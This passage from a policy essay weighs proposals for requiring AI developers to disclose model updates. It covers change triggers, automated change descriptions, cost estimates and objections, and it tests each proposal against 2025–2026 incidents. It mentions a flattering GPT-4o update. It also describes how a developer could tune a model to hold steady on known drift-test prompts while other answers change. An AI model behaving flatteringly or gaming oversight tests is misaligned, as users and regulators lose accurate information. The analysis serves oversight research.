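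PHP's announcement of 20 October could also be a model for changes that are urgent but not immediate. A developer that needs a day to finish a fix could tell business customers the hour at which a safeguard will change, without naming the weakness. The notice would be of little use to an attacker unless he already knew the weakness and hurried to use it. With such notice, Darcy's clients could have avoided starting an intake interview just before the model began to refuse.

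## Proposals for deciding which changes need notice

Security teams mostly announce one kind of change, a fix for a known flaw. AI developers also change a model's tone, its reasoning time and its tools, and few customers care about all of these. A disclosure rule therefore needs a way to pick out the changes that matter. Three recent proposals use different methods: testing the model's behaviour and tracking its components, sorting updates by purpose, and identifying what a particular user relies on.

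### Triggers for behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each tied to its own duty.

The capability trigger applies when an update moves a model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes how it handles a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The developer would then have to repeat the full evaluation that the EU AI Act requires for models with systemic risk.

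Under the drift trigger, a developer must update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount, whether or not its scores change. The developer could measure this by converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and comparing the numbers from the old and new versions. It could also count how often the model still produces a required format, since some customers' software has to read the output.

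The component trigger applies, without any measurement, whenever the developer changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The developer must log the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger is the easiest to obey and enforce because an engineer knows whether she has edited a system prompt. But its list of components omits the model's weights, so a developer could retrain a model and stay below the capability and drift thresholds without having to log the change. Adding weights to the list would close that gap with little extra work.

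Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and leave open both how to calibrate them and how long the reporting period should be. The length of that period matters because some changes are reversed quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started, and Anthropic removed Claude Code's length limit after four days. If the rule allowed ten working days, as China's filing rules do, a developer could make and undo a change like these before an entry was due.

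### Sorting updates by type

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes basing the level of assessment on an update's purpose. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would need a simpler assessment or none. The Future Society also wants to encourage safety improvements but does not explain how. One way would be to exempt them from assessment before release.

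Under the EU Code of Practice, a company need not start its risk assessment from scratch for a "safely derived" model, meaning one that is no more capable than the model it came from and has safeguards that are no weaker. The Future Society would apply the same reasoning to updates. It also recommends standardised public documentation for all model changes, which would help customers more than the risk assessments would.

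A developer can classify an update by purpose before testing it, but the classification depends on what the developer thinks it is doing. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was a subtle improvement, so it would probably have chosen the lighter assessment. By contrast, a company that put an unchanged model into a new phone app would have to do the fullest assessment.

Developers could also abuse the safety category by labeling other changes as safety updates, as the dispute over Anthropic's motives for Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggests. If safety updates get looser notice requirements, someone other than the developer has to be able to check whether a change belongs in that category.

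### What a particular user relies on

Ferrario and Hatherley designed their rule for systems with a defined purpose, such as medical software. Before release, the provider lists the qualities the system needs to work properly and decides how to measure each. It also sorts the possible results into levels. If an update moves the system to another level, the provider must take stronger action, such as restoring the old version or having the system reassessed.

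Their disclosure rule covers updates that stay within a level. The provider compares the latest measurements with those taken at deployment and tells users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the list of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the list after update i, Δ is the distance between the two, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

They illustrate the rule with an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It reads brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. After eight months, new scanner firmware changes the images, so the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. Doctors who are used to its earlier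 recommendations don't know this.

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule would work, with a threshold of 0.10.

| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strokes detected | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Share of false alarms | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.12 |

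The total exceeds the threshold, so the provider must tell the doctors. If the provider had measured only detection and false alarms, the total would have been 0.03 and it would not have had to tell them. The provider's choice of measurements can therefore determine whether it must give notice.

Ferrario and Hatherley would put the notice on the screen where doctors make the decision. Their sample banner gives the date and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors could tap it for a comparison, and auditors would get a full record.

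The notice also helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose that four days after the update, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about it follows the system's recommendation to monitor a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposed rule, the hospital would have to acknowledge the notice. If the change fell below the threshold, there would be a record that the provider had judged it too small to disclose, and a reviewer could challenge that decision.

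Comparing each update with the original deployment prevents a provider from making a large change without notice through many small steps. But once the total change has passed the threshold, every later update would trigger another notice unless the system moved back towards its old behaviour. The provider would probably need to reset the baseline after each notice. A hospital that bought the system last month would need a different baseline anyway, because it started with a later version.

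The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer can't know what each customer relies on. *Zeno* (2023), which includes interviews with 18 people who build AI products, describes a team that switched from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's because, after an update, Google's no longer transcribed fillers such as "um". Most customers would have welcomed that change, but this team's product needed the fillers. A company that builds a product is better placed to choose the measurements, but it needs to know when the underlying model has changed. It could use a component log to find out when to run the comparison.

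### Automatic descriptions of changes

Once a trigger requires a notice, the developer must still work out what to write. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, tried to automate part of that work. They compared the results of six commercial models, three that labelled images and three that answered questions, before and after an update.

Their software grouped similar examples on which the two versions performed differently and suggested a description of each group, such as "people skiing". A person could check the description against a small sample and correct it. The finished "ChangeList" is a searchable report of where the model improved and got worse.

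Some large declines did not show up in average scores. Google's image model improved overall between November 2020 and February 2022, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. Its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper with an old picture archive. Across the three image models, the researchers found 63 significant declines on particular groups of images.

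The lists were far from complete. For the image models, the groups explained only 5.3% to 16.7% of the variation in how results had changed. The method also needs test questions with known answers, so it is poorly suited to a change in tone.

Eyuboglu and colleagues showed a prototype to eight people who built or used such models. All eight said a ChangeList could persuade them not to adopt an update, though one doubted that developers would keep the old version available. The users found existing notices vague. One said that rerunning a large benchmark after every update would be expensive, and another said their project had no test set. Developers therefore can't assume that customers will discover important changes themselves.

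#### Later methods

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested methods that don't need correct answers. In one, both versions of a model answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, software groups the differences that recur, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. A judge model then checks the summaries on 500 other prompts.

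The researchers used this method to compare a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, and found undocumented differences. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. A business that displays the model's answers as plain text would want to know that before switching.

The method failed on a model that the researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The assumption rarely showed in its answers to these prompts, so there was little to compare. Kempf and colleagues say their methods are not yet ready to serve on their own as a safety audit.

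In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for much finer differences, such as whether one model is better at predicting exclamation marks after emotional statements. This detail may be useful to researchers, but it is too much for an ordinary change notice.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes testing whether the developer's own description of an update is accurate. Before training, the developer states which inputs the update should affect and publishes a hash of the statement, so that it can't change the statement later without being noticed. After training, it runs the old and new versions of the model on inputs outside that set and counts how often their decisions differ.

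Updates affected much more than their descriptions suggested. When the researchers trained models for a particular subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, even though accuracy there rose by 1.1 points. A developer that honestly announced better medical answers could still leave its legal customers wrongly believing that nothing had changed for them.

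Usama and Qadir reduced the spread of changes outside the declared area by also training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on ordinary prompts. With a few hundred to a few thousand samples, they could then certify that some updates changed no more than 5% of decisions outside that area. Some updates passed on multiple-choice questions and similar decisions, but none passed on open-ended chat.

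### Five changes under the triggers

The next table applies Abraham and Bucknall's triggers to changes from 2025 and 2026. It assumes that the component log is public and that an entry is due by the next working day.

| Change | Trigger | Who would learn of it, and when | Would the notice have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Drift, if the test prompts included personal conversations | Businesses using the model, when OpenAI updated its documentation | Little for ChatGPT users, who noticed within a day or so; more for businesses using the alias |
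| Claude Code's lower default effort, 4 March 2026 | Component (computing budget) | Readers of the log, by 5 March | Slightly, because Anthropic had announced it; a complete entry would also have named Enterprise customers |
| Claude Code's caching bug, 26 March 2026 | Arguably component for the planned change; none for the bug until Anthropic found it | Readers of the log, by 27 March for the planned change and in April for the bug | Yes, as a date to compare with their symptoms |
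| Claude Code's length limit, 16 April 2026 | Component (system prompt) | Readers of the log, by 17 April | Yes, because it was a known change that users could have tested |
| Fable 5's switch to visible safeguards, June 2026 | Component (classifier and routing) | Readers of the log, by the next working day | Yes, for researchers who needed to know which answers to distrust |

The component trigger covers four of the five changes, if the list of components includes how much of its earlier reasoning the model can access. The capability trigger would probably have covered none of them. Even the length limit had passed Anthropic's pre-release tests, so a capability trigger based on those tests would not have required notice of it.

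The drift trigger might have fired before the GPT-4o launch, even though OpenAI had no test for flattery. But OpenAI wanted the new version to answer differently, so a large drift score alone would not have worried anyone. Kempf and colleagues' method might have produced a sentence such as "the new version praises the user more often", which would have been harder to dismiss and would have supported the testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

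The Fable 5 case shows how the capability trigger could require a full re-evaluation even when a developer changes a safeguard. If the safety tests had included requests about AI research, Anthropic's switch to open refusals could have counted as a significant change. An urgent filter against a jailbreak could also count as one. Abraham and Bucknall do not exempt safety fixes, so a law based on their triggers should let a developer strengthen a safeguard before re-evaluating the model.

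The Future Society's categories would not clearly require a full assessment for any of the five changes. Claude Code is a developer tool, so a literal reading could exempt all three of its changes. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, the answer would depend on the user. A programmer who kept sessions open overnight would have needed to know about the caching change, while one who started a new session each morning might not have noticed it.

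### How much work notices would take

The Future Society counted 143 updates over sixteen months, or about 1.8 a month for each of the five developers. If the 61.1% of updates that could raise systemic risk each needed a comprehensive assessment, each developer would have to complete roughly one a month. A large company could manage that, but assessments that took several weeks each would delay releases.

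Changes to components are far more frequent, but nobody outside the companies can count them. Claude Code sometimes gets more than one new version in a day. Outsiders can detect some of the changes that hosting companies make. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 14 endpoints at Fireworks AI and found about 2.2 suspected changes a year per endpoint. That would mean about 31 notices a year, and probably more, since they counted only large shifts.

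For a rough estimate, suppose a developer changes a component every working day and makes one update a month that needs full re-evaluation. The staff times below are guesses.

| Duty | Times a month | Work each time | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| Drift test on 10,000 prompts | 20 | 1 hour and $63 | 20 hours and $1,260 |
| Full re-evaluation | 1 | 200 hours | 200 hours |

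The $63 figure is based on assumed lengths of 100 tokens per prompt and 500 per answer, at the GPT-4.1 prices Chauvin and colleagues used, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Testing a coding tool would cost much more, because each task can involve hundreds of steps.

Even if these guesses are wrong by a factor of three, logging a change still costs much less than re-evaluating the model. A law could therefore require log entries for many kinds of changes but should require re-evaluation for only a few.

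### Objections

#### Too many notices

Reading the log could take far more time than writing it. If a business customer spends two minutes on each of 20 entries, that takes 40 minutes a month. For 10,000 such customers, the total is nearly 6,700 hours, while the developer spends five hours writing the entries. This supports Ferrario and Hatherley's argument that disclosing everything to everyone would do harm.

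Most customers need a change log only when something goes wrong. If a customer's product fails on Tuesday, they can look up what changed on Monday and ignore the rest of the month. The developer would send direct messages only about the few changes it expects to affect results. A machine-readable log would also let customers filter entries by product and component, though Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers offered one.

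An important change can be hard to find in a long log. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024), a study, covers more than 680,000 recorded edits to 100,000 open models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Some edits changed how a model ran, while others only added a housekeeping file. A good log would put these in separate categories and state the expected effect of each change, so that readers can tell a new default setting from a cosmetic repair.

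#### Tuning to the tests

A developer that knows which prompts a regulator uses to measure drift can keep the model's answers to those prompts steady while its other answers change. The training method that Usama and Qadir used to limit unwanted changes could be misused to do this, by copying the old model's answers only on the test prompts.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set. They admit this would only reduce the problem. The component trigger is less vulnerable because the duty to log a new system prompt doesn't depend on a score, although a dishonest company could still leave the change out.

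Outside testing is a check on both kinds of evasion, and it is already practical on a large scale. Chauvin and colleagues tried their text-only detection method on 131 endpoints from 34 companies. But six of the nine developers in the scorecard restrict benchmarking in some way, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a fixed period.

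The condition about commercial aims is too narrow because it could exclude testing companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and businesses that want to check whether a supplier has changed a model. The law could instead exclude people who use the answers to train a competing model, which is the main thing developers' contracts are meant to prevent. The notification should also come after the test, because a developer that knew about a test in advance could give the tester special treatment.

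#### Arbitrary thresholds

Under any numerical threshold, some updates will require notice while nearly identical ones will not. That is true of most legal limits, and companies can plan around a clear number more easily than around the word "substantial". But a threshold below the model's ordinary variation would be useless.

That variation is large in chat. Usama and Qadir found that processing the same requests in different batches, with no change to the model, altered the substance of 11% to 21% of open-ended answers. A rule requiring notice whenever 5% of chat answers changed would therefore apply even when the developer had not updated the model. Averages over many answers vary less, so a regulator could base the threshold on the share of refusals or the average answer length instead.

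Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer that runs 20 drift tests a month at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one alarm a month even if nothing has changed. Before sending a notice, it could repeat the test or require a larger shift.

#### Small firms

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, argues that transparency laws favour large companies. In *AI Model Facts*, published on the firm's website, Perault writes that penalties for inaccurate disclosures make compliance expensive, and that a start-up may have no lawyer to check its disclosures. He prefers a short label with the model's release date, the date its training data ends, its languages, the company's location, a link to its terms and perhaps some standard benchmark scores.

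Developers of base models would have to update the label if they knew that a "material component" had changed or was wrong. In context, the term seems to mean an item on the label, not a part of the AI system. On that reading, none of the three Claude Code changes would have required an update, and neither would a new safety classifier. The label could help someone choose a model, but it would rarely help them find out why the model had started to behave differently.

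Perault's concern about cost is fair, but it applies much more to risk assessments than to dated log entries. At the rate assumed above, a start-up that changes its system prompt twice a month would need half an hour to log both changes. A law could protect it from large fines for honest mistakes by giving it time to correct an entry.

#### Open models

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can modify them, so the original developer can't report every change. Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers mainly for hosted models and left open-weight models to later work.

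People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have little need for notice, since the weights change only if the users replace them. A hosting company's customers do need notice, because the host can lower the model's numerical precision, add a filter or substitute another version. The host should be required to log those changes, since it knows what it has done. A company that fine-tunes an open model and sells access to it should also log its own changes and name the version it started from.

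Perault would exempt companies that fine-tune open models from most disclosure because they can't know how the original developer trained the model. That is a good reason not to ask them about its training data, but it doesn't excuse them from telling customers when they rewrite the system prompt.
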